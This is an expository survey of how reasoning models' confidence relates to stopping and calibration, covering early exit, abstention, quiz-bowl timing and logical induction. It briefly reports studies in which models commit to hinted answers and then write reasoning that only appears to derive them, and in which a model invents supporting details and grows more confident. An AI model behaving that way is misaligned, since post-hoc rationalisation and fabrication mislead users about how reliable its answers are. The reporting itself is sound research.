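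Such a table lets the system stop at different times on different problems. Suppose we split the programs into two equal groups by the fault-finding model's confidence at 2,000 tokens, when the model is right on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. By 4,000 tokens, its accuracy has fallen to 75% on the first group and risen to 45% on the second. With L = 0 and a deduction of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, stopping on every program at 4,000 tokens scores 0.48, as before. Stopping at 2,000 tokens on the first group and 4,000 on the second scores an average of 0.535.

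Checking progress also uses compute, and in this example a check is worthwhile only if its compute penalty is below 0.055 per program, or about 1,800 tokens. A short forced answer on a copy of the trace would usually use far fewer tokens, but running the model ten more times to see whether its answers agree would use far more. Hansen and Zilberstein included the penalty for checking in their calculation, so their system also chooses how long to run before the next check and may decide not to check at all.

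Their method assumes that the system can measure how good its current answer is. They acknowledged that this is often untrue even for a route planner, which can calculate the length of its tour but not how much longer it is than the shortest one. For a reasoning model, the table is only as reliable as the confidence estimates it uses. An evaluator can test the method by comparing its net score with that of the best fixed stopping point, chosen on separate questions. If the method doesn't score higher, the checks aren't worth the compute they use.

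The same reasoning applies to abstaining partway through the reasoning trace. The system in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) estimates the value of a trace as the model writes it, and abstains when the estimate is too low. At every abstention rate tested, it got a larger share of its answered questions right than systems that decided before the reasoning began or at one fixed point. However, it generally saved fewer tokens than systems that decided at the start, except at high abstention rates.

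On GSM8K, 92% of the model's answers were correct when it abstained on 10% of the questions, and 99% were correct when it abstained on 90%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1 and compute use isn't penalized, abstaining on 10% scores about 0.76 per question and abstaining on 90% scores about 0.10. If L = 20, the scores are about −0.61 and 0.08. A developer therefore needs to know the penalty before choosing the abstention rate.

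### What a model's confidence says about stopping

In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence predicts the value of further reasoning. They took 480 reasoning traces from a Nemotron model on AIME 2024 and forced a trial answer before each "Wait". They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which they did not treat as a calibrated chance of being right. Trial answers with higher confidence were still more likely to be correct and to match the final answer. The average gain from continuing fell sharply as confidence rose.

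After its confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many traces it wrote over 10,000 more. If the score deducts 0.03 per thousand tokens, the median continuation loses 0.053, so it raises the score only if it increases accuracy by more than five percentage points.

One response is an early-exit method, which ends the reasoning as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues tested one called DEER on Nemotron-Nano-8B. On AIME 2025, it cut token use by 20%, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 39.8%. On the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench, it cut token use by 85%, and accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.4%. One possible reason is that each token in a program can be highly probable even when the program fails its tests.

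Whether early exit is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how much the score deducts for compute. On LiveCodeBench, early exit cut the average run from 11,761 tokens to 1,731 and lowered accuracy by 26.8 points. If a correct answer scores 1, the two versions break even at a deduction of about 0.027 per thousand tokens. Runs without early exit score higher when the deduction is smaller than that. At 0.03, the shorter runs score slightly higher, with 0.12 against 0.09.

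Hosseini and colleagues also used a method called ConfSFT to train models to predict their confidence partway through a reasoning trace. They did not reward shorter reasoning during training or apply a stopping rule in use. ConfSFT reduced the average number of tokens by 10% to 19% in four models, and by up to 25% on a single benchmark. The changes in average accuracy were not statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron-Nano-8B scored 45.1% after the training but used only 5% fewer tokens.

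Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) claim in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models can already identify when to stop, but ordinary sampling hides this ability. In one of their examples, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then generated another 452. When they used a search that kept the four most probable chains of reasoning at each step, accuracy on 100 problems from MATH-500 rose from 84% to 92%, and the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609.

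This is good evidence that shorter, better chains exist and that the model assigns them high probability, but weaker evidence that a model can recognise when to stop during a single run. The example of the 452 extra tokens uses the answer key to identify when the model was first right. The search also extends several chains at once, and all of them count against the budget.

### Scoring timing in quiz bowl

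Quiz bowl, a competition for school and university teams, has long scored the decision about when to answer. A moderator reads a question whose clues go from obscure to easy, and a player may buzz in at any point. A right answer typically earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5, after which the other team can hear the rest of the question. In the terms used above, L is 0.5 and the threshold for answering is one third.

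A player above the threshold may still do better to wait, depending on how likely an opponent is to answer first. Suppose answering now has a 60% chance of being right and is worth 4 points on average, while answering after the next clue has an 80% chance and is worth 7. If there is a 30% chance that an opponent answers first, waiting is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points, ignoring what the opponent gains, so the player should wait. If that chance is 50%, waiting is worth only 3.5 points and the player should buzz now.

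*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used the game of the same name to test computers. It separated guessing the answer from deciding when to buzz, and scored the buzzing by a system's chance of beating human players, using records of when people buzzed and whether they were right. *GRACE* (2025) later compared the confidence of models and people by how early and how accurately they answered questions whose clues became progressively easier.

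An evaluator can score a reasoning model in the same way as a quiz-bowl player, replacing clues with token budgets and the opponent's buzz with the moment when a user stops waiting. Unlike the player, who improves by hearing new clues, the model has the whole question from the start and improves only by computing. It would earn 1 for a correct answer given before the user left, lose L for a wrong one, and earn 0 if it was still reasoning.

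## How confidence changes when reasoning is cut short or extended

A model can time its answer well only if its confidence follows its progress. The fault-finding model's confidence keeps rising after its accuracy starts to fall. Two studies from 2025 tested whether further reasoning brings a real model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Two opposite findings

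*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder multiple-choice questions. They stated their confidence by picking one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: calibration error, Brier score and ranking right answers above wrong ones. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On the trivia set NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

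The researchers then cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence at each cut. They used only the trivia questions, where reasoning barely changes accuracy, so any change in calibration came mostly from changes in confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as they were given more of the trace. The other models showed no consistent trend, and a few got worse. R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 with no reasoning to 0.042 after its full trace, while its accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 72.7%.

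The improvement seems to depend on what the model does with the extra text. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove backtracking and rejected alternatives from the reasoning traces, leaving only the steps that supported the answer. This raised the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning. When they added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve. The experiments are therefore good evidence for letting a model finish its reasoning, but not for making it continue after that.

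Two details weaken the headline figure. The results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets, so one row is probably a copying error. In a supplementary test that asked for confidence in words alone, Qwen3 still did better with thinking, with an error of 0.079 on TriviaQA against 0.169 without it. The format in which models give their confidence matters more than the likely copying error. When the models wrote a number directly instead of choosing a band, R1-Distill-Qwen's error on TriviaQA rose to 0.184, hardly better than the 0.195 of its non-reasoning counterpart. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 did worse than its counterpart, with an error of 0.306 against 0.217.

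Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found the opposite in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels, asked models to predict them, and scored the four levels from 0 to 3. They counted a model as overconfident if its labels were too high on average.

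On 300 climate statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. On a second set, which asked how sure cancer researchers are that various substances cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% between 0 and 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% at a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the 3.3-point rise could easily be chance, but the 9.3-point fall is less likely to be.

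### What could reconcile them

Yoon and colleagues asked each model how likely its own answer was to be right, whereas Lacombe and colleagues asked how confident the scientists were, so the confidence level was itself the answer. Lacombe's study did not ask how sure the model was of its label. If Gemini labels a statement "very high" and the IPCC labels it "high", Gemini counts as one level overconfident whether it was 90% or only 40% sure. The rise from 6% to 21.3% shows that short reasoning made the model overrate the evidence for climate findings, but gives little indication of whether the model would have known that its labels were unreliable.

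Another possible explanation is that reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. Some of that gain may come from finding the labels themselves, since the IPCC publishes its reports online with the labels printed beside the statements, but it does show that the model lacked information. Reasoning also helps less when a model has misread a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that extra reasoning improved accuracy much less on visual perception than on text and symbols.

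A lack of facts can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues saw calibration improve on trivia, where reasoning also adds few facts. Reasoning may have helped the models detect gaps in their knowledge. Other models respond differently to the same kind of question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b was initially uncertain about a factual question, then invented details that supported one answer and became more confident as it added them. At higher reasoning effort, it attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

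*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the reverse pattern on tasks with several valid solutions, where longer reasoning made models less sure that they had found them all. As the tasks became more complex, models with long traces lowered their confidence, while those with short traces stayed confident and missed more solutions. A likely reason is that finding new solutions gives a model evidence that its earlier list was incomplete, whereas reasoning about a half-remembered fact provides no such correction.

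The effect of reasoning length on confidence also depends on the model and its training. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions about videos, some of them unanswerable from the video. Thinking made one model decline 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but a second model declined fewer of them with thinking than without. Cutting a third model's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed the training and kept the budgets fixed. Adding calibration training before reinforcement learning cut the calibration error at 10,000 tokens from 22.7 to 11.0 percentage points, with similar accuracy, and lowered it at every other budget tested.

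These results only partly support the idea that forced reasoning harms calibration while natural reasoning helps it. The failed "Wait," experiment fits that idea, but the Gemini results don't fit it well. A thinking budget only limits how much a model can reason, and 384 tokens is a low limit, so the overconfidence grew where the model had little room to reason. Forcing a model to continue can also help if something made it stop too soon, as it did in the experiment with irrelevant text described below.

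### Confidence in the present answer and in eventual success

A confidence stated partway through a trace can refer to the answer the model would give now or to the one it would reach with more reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the fault-finding model outputs a confidence of 60%, but it would be right only 20% of the time if stopped there. Its accuracy reaches 60% by 4,000 tokens. The stated confidence is therefore exactly right as the chance of finding the fault by 4,000 tokens, but 40 points too high as the chance that the current answer is correct.

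*CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes between confidence before and after thinking. Before thinking, a model can only estimate whether it can solve the question, so the right target is its success rate over many attempts. After thinking, it can judge a particular answer, so the target is whether that answer is right. Training a model towards the same target in both cases would penalise it for a sensible early estimate that one unlucky attempt contradicted.

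Studies of confidence within a trace compare it with different targets. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities became worse calibrated as reasoning progressed, but it compared confidence at every step with whether the final answer was correct. The paper acknowledges that this is a mismatch for early steps. Its result is about predicting eventual success, so it doesn't contradict the improvement that Yoon and colleagues measured by forcing an answer at each cut.

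An evaluator can estimate the correct confidence for a forced answer by sampling. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) forces an answer from several copies of the same cut trace. If 6 of 20 answers are correct, the model has about a 30% chance of being right at that point. Letting the same 20 copies reason to the next stop before answering would estimate its chance of being right there. These two chances can differ, so the prompt for an anytime answer should ask for the chance that the answer given now is right. An evaluator who also wants a forecast should ask for it separately and name the later budget.

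### Rising confidence in wrong answers

Even with a clear target, high confidence late in a trace can be misleading. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for trial answers throughout its reasoning on AIME problems (*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, 2026). They measured confidence in each answer as the average probability of its tokens. Traces that ended correctly averaged 12,000 tokens, and those that ended wrongly averaged more than 25,000. Confidence tended to rise in both groups and separated them better early in the trace than late.

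*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result for mathematics problems with images. As Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned, the probability of its eventual answer grew at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Damani and colleagues explained that some of this growth is expected once the trace already contains the answer.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues responded with a stopping rule based on both current and past confidence. It stops the reasoning when confidence is high or when too many steps have been unstable, with early unstable steps counting for more. A step is unstable if twice its confidence, minus the previous step's confidence, is below 0.55. For example, a step with a confidence of 0.60 is stable if the previous step's confidence was 0.50 (2 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.70), but unstable if it was 0.70 (2 × 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.50). The rule used 25–50% fewer tokens than full-length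 reasoning.

High early confidence is also ambiguous, because models often become confident early both in correct traces and in traces where they have taken a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models problems with a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. They counted a trace as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. In shortcut traces, the model tended to commit to the answer early, then write reasoning that appeared to derive it. In the other traces, confidence rose more gradually.

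The model's own statements did a poor job of identifying shortcut traces. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, they ranked shortcut traces above honest ones 76% of the time when the hint was explicit, but only 41% of the time when it was hidden in the question's number, which is worse than guessing. A measure of how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were on a few candidates scored 78% with explicit hints and 87% with hidden ones. An evaluator who sees high confidence at the first stop should therefore check whether the question contains something that gives the answer away, for example by rerunning the question without the suspected hint.

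### The surrounding text

Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons and how confident it is. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare before olympiad-level mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Across all the models and conditions tested, including conversations with unrelated earlier questions, reasoning shrank by up to 74%. For Qwen3-32B, which they examined more closely, most of the missing text was checking that the model would normally have done after finding a first candidate answer.

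Researchers took reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written without any extra text, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was. It gave the highest possible confidence on 62.0% of them. When they placed the same traces after 128 tokens of irrelevant text, the share rose to 68.0%, and after 16,000 tokens it was 90.4%. The reasoning was identical each time, so its length can't have caused the difference. These figures don't include accuracy, so they don't show which confidence level was closest to the truth. But confidence that shifts this much for no relevant reason can't be well calibrated in every setting.

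In the same study, Rodionov and colleagues made models check their work again after the shortened reasoning. Gemma 4 31B had scored 67.0% with the irrelevant text. The extra check raised its score to 68.3% with the text still present and to 71.8% when the researchers removed the text before the check, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. An evaluator comparing budgets should therefore keep the surrounding text the same across them. If the deployed model will review code after a long conversation, the test should include a conversation of similar length.

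### When a confidence score measures length

Wrong traces are usually longer, so a score that only tracks length can appear to detect errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found this problem in a score that some systems use to discard bad reasoning. The score is the model's lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens in the trace. Mallappa used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to generate 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows how often each method ranked a right trace above a wrong one for the same problem, where 0.50 is chance.

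| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens did at least as well as measuring confidence, and the confidence score was no better than chance once Mallappa removed the part that length could predict. This is because a longer trace has more chances to reach an extreme, just as the coldest week in ten years is usually colder than the coldest week in one, even if the climate hasn't changed. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect, because token confidence drifts slowly. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within traces, which destroys the drift but keeps the values, most of the score's decline with length disappeared.

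The lowest average confidence so far can only fall or stay the same as a trace continues. An evaluator who plotted it at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens could therefore conclude that the model was losing confidence when only the trace had grown longer. Measuring confidence in the current answer again at each stop avoids this problem.

The study covers one small model and two benchmarks, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Mallappa did find a faint signal that didn't reduce to length, in rapid fluctuations from token to token. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the full sequence of token confidences contains information about correctness that simple summaries miss. Mallappa's advice to report how well length alone predicts correctness, then test what the score adds, applies to any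 such claim. Length accounted for much of the benefit of Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues' stopping rule. The savings nearly vanished when they rescaled the rule so that longer traces didn't accumulate higher instability scores.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that a small model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, but it also reports a calibration error of only 0.015 at the largest budget. The two figures can't both be right for the same answers, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when the gaps are averaged, but not when their sizes are added up. With only 47 questions, the study would be weak evidence about budgets even if the figures were consistent.

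### Comparing confidence at fixed stops

Most of these experiments used small open models or models released in 2025, and the direction of the effect varied between models and tasks. So a developer can't assume that a current model becomes better calibrated with more reasoning. The developer can find out by giving the model the same questions at the same fixed stops, asking for an answer and a confidence at each stop, and comparing the results question by question. As before, traces that finish early keep their answer and confidence at later stops.

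Suppose the evaluator tests the fault-finding model on 200 programs at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its stated confidence rises from 80% to 90%, while its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. For each program, the change in overconfidence is the change in stated confidence minus the change in correctness, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The programs might divide as follows.

| Answer at 4,000, then 8,000 | Share of programs | Change in overconfidence | Change in Brier score |
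|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 35% | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Right, wrong | 25% | +1.10 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, right | 5% | −0.90 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, wrong | 35% | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| Average | | +0.30 | +0.21 |

The average rise in overconfidence has a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.37, and the rise in the Brier score has one of 0.16 to 0.26. Both intervals exclude zero, so the deterioration is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the evaluator had treated the two stops as separate samples of 200 programs, the first interval would have been wider, at 0.20 to 0.40. Pairing the results by program narrows the interval because many programs have the same result at both stops, and their difficulty cancels out. With several traces per program, the evaluator should average the differences within each program before calculating the interval, since traces on the same program aren't independent.

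In the table, 0.10 of the 0.30 rise in overconfidence comes from higher stated confidence and 0.20 from lost accuracy. Retraining the model to keep saying 80% would fix only the first part. It would also be sensible to repeat the test on a sample of questions with a different confidence format, because Yoon and colleagues got very different results when models chose a confidence band than when they wrote a number.

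Users of closed models usually choose an effort setting instead of a token budget. Raschka counts roughly five or six settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Evaluators can make the same comparison by running every question at every setting. But each setting produces its own trace, so each question needs several runs to distinguish the effect of effort from ordinary variation between samples.

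A test with a stated deadline should record the model's confidence in the answer it has when time runs out. Accuracy under deadlines varies widely between models. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) scores the decision a model has in force while new text keeps arriving. In that test, switching off reasoning made two models, Terra and Luna, about a second faster. Terra still made the right decision 81.9% of the time when untimed, and its timed score rose. Luna's untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points, and its timed score also fell. If Luna's confidence didn't fall with its accuracy, users would have no warning that the faster mode was much less reliable. The evaluator can check this by comparing confidence and accuracy in the two modes on the same decisions, with the same deadline stated in both prompts.

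## How to judge confidence in claims that more computation would settle

Giving a model 8,000 tokens instead of 4,000 to find the faulty line in a program changes only its confidence in its answer, since the faulty line is the same either way. Mathematics has the clearest examples. The claim "the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7" is already true or false, and a week of computing would settle it. A system with one second to answer can't do that, so 10% seems a sensible level of confidence.

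Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a 10% probability that the digit is a 7. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. An ideal reasoner therefore has to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument applies to the claim that it isn't, so the probability of a 7 has to be 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a version of this argument and notes that philosophers and statisticians have known of the problem since at least 1950.

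Logical uncertainty is doubt about what a known computation will produce. Thinking for longer can remove it, unlike doubt about how an unseen coin landed. Mathematicians face it all the time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives 1/ln N as a reasonable first guess for the chance that a large number N is prime. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰ that is 0.43%, even though the number either is prime or isn't.

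Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no program can compute a consistent set of probabilities that gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. Because no computer can meet that ideal standard, an evaluator has to judge a system against what it could have worked out with the compute it had.

### Comparing forecasts made on the same budget

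A proper score still rewards honesty on claims that more computation would settle, because a system that believes a claim is 10% likely minimises its expected penalty by stating 10%. For example, about one in ten of the known digits of pi is a 7, even though the digits aren't random. A system that always gives 10% as the probability that a digit is a 7 therefore gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

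Evaluators have difficulty comparing systems that computed for different lengths of time. Suppose four systems forecast whether each of many digits near the trillionth is a 7.

| Budget | What the system does | Brier score | Baseline on that budget | Excess penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | States 10% every time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One second | States 30% every time | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
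| One week | Computes the digit, states 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One week | Computes the digit, states 10% or 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last system found every digit but understated its confidence. Its Brier score is still far better than that of the one-second system that stated 10%, even though the one-second system made the best use of its time. Subtracting a baseline, the score of the best known method on the same budget, corrects for the difference in time. The score stays proper because nothing a system states can change the baseline. A skill score wouldn't work for the one-week systems because it divides by the baseline, which is zero for them. A user choosing a system should still look at the raw scores, since someone who can wait a week will get the digit itself.

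The 10% baseline assumes that nobody has a shortcut. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, know of no proof either way on whether a program can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The baseline also depends on what the system can compute. A number near 10¹⁰⁰ has a 0.43% chance of being prime, which is a fair baseline for a system that knows only the number's size. Finding that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the chance to 1.6%. A standard program can test whether the number is prime in a fraction of a second, so the baseline for a system that can run code is that program's result.

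Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a minimum standard for any method that assigns probabilities quickly in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They named the test after Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many sequences begin with a 1. A forecaster that gave each of the nine first digits an equal chance would assign about 11% to a 1 and do worse than one that used Benford's law.

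### Beliefs as market prices

A constant forecast is a good baseline for digits of pi, but many mathematical claims follow patterns that a reasoner could learn. A proof search doesn't capture this learning. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that a search with a fixed budget either finds a proof or doesn't, so it provides no graded confidence in the meantime.

Logical induction, a theory developed by Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's team, treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are programs that place orders based on past and current prices, and their running time must be bounded by a polynomial in the number of days. The reasoner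 is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner fails the test. A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If it buys ten shares of one claim at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once a theorem shows that at least one of them is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

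Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this requirement. The program lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain very little. Such prices always exist if orders change gradually as prices change. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents".

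The requirement leads to several kinds of good judgement. A very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. The claim that it will do so on a particular input is quick to write down but slow to prove. A logical inductor learns the pattern, and its price on day n for the nth such claim approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program would take to run. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and collecting the payouts. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

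Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Among claims priced near 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this frequency converges. It may not if many claims depend on the same fact. Suppose claims come in successive groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the claims in each group are true only if that group's unpredictable digit is even. A sensible forecaster gives every claim a 50% probability, but the last group makes up 90% of the total. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the 1,111 claims are true, and the forecaster looks badly underconfident. An evaluator should therefore treat claims that depend on the same unknown fact as one group when working out how much evidence they provide.

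### What the theory leaves open

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An inductor could therefore price every true claim at zero for its first million days, so no finite set of forecasts can show whether a system is a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long an inductor will take to give each theorem a high price, because such a program could also decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible.

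The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and nobody can direct it towards a chosen claim such as Goldbach's conjecture. It was presented as a theoretical ideal, "not intended for practical use". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation a task needs.

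Mercier and colleagues make a similar objection to any probability that a program reaches only in the limit. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve as the sample grows. Without a known rate of improvement, the program's answer at a particular deadline could be arbitrarily far from its eventual one.

Later theories have changed the problem more than they have solved it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer judge an agent by its decisions. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of pi. Ordinary decision theory can only recommend computing the digit, but if the digit is unpredictable in practice, the agent should take the 0.6. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. It must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps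 predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, and may keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the actual rewards fall short of the predictions. This agent, too, learns to choose well only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could provide practical betting odds for a single problem like Goldbach's conjecture.

A different approach tries to formalise the rough arguments mathematicians use to estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes that an estimator should treat two parts of a problem as independent until an argument reveals a connection. It lists six desirable properties for such an estimator, but its authors knew of none that had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors easily.

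An evaluator can turn that last idea and the traders of logical induction into a practical test. The evaluator fixes some simple betting rules in advance and runs them against the system's recorded forecasts. If the system prices a $1 bet on "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a rule that always sells gains an average of 20 cents per claim. Over 100 digits it would gain about $20, with a standard error of $3. Each rule should use no more compute than the system had. If a rule keeps making money on new claims, the system made an error that it could have avoided within its budget.

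### Recording a forecast before the answer arrives

For an open conjecture, the evaluator can record the system's probability now and score it when someone settles the question, which can happen suddenly. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn each list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map can also be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map.

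In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls confirming this a tedious but simple exercise. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero.

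Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) explains that a map of this degree would normally have a determinant with about 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map, but said that checking this one was extremely quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) gave a computer-checked proof in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day as the announcement.

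The claims "a counterexample exists" and "this map is a counterexample" need different baselines. Before anyone had found the map, no quick calculation could settle whether a counterexample existed, so a fair baseline would be the recorded views of specialists or the fate of similar conjectures. But a system that has the map and can run algebra software should be almost certain of the second claim. If it states only 90%, it incurs a penalty of 0.01 that a short calculation would have avoided. An evaluator should also ask any system that calls a conjecture false for a counterexample, if it can produce one, because the claim may then be checkable at once.

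The forecast must be recorded before the discovery, along with the exact claim, the budget and the tools the system had. Shortly after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that opinion was divided. This one reply is weak evidence of what mathematicians thought, but it suggests that a model whose training data predates a discovery can still give a forecast afterwards if it can't search the web. An evaluator who relies on this must be sure that the training data does predate the discovery.

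### Which claims get settled

Wolpert and Kinney's *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* defines a mathematician's calibration against the answers the mathematical community would give in the far future. An evaluator can wait only a few years, and the claims that mathematicians settle in that time aren't a random sample. For example, the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, where a single map was enough to refute it, but is still open in two.

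Suppose a system gives each of 100 conjectures an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are. Over the next five years, mathematicians prove 8 of the 80 true ones and find counterexamples to 10 of the 20 false ones. Of the 18 settled conjectures, 8, or 44%, are true. The system looks overconfident by 36 percentage points although it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.37 on the settled conjectures but would be 0.16 on all 100.

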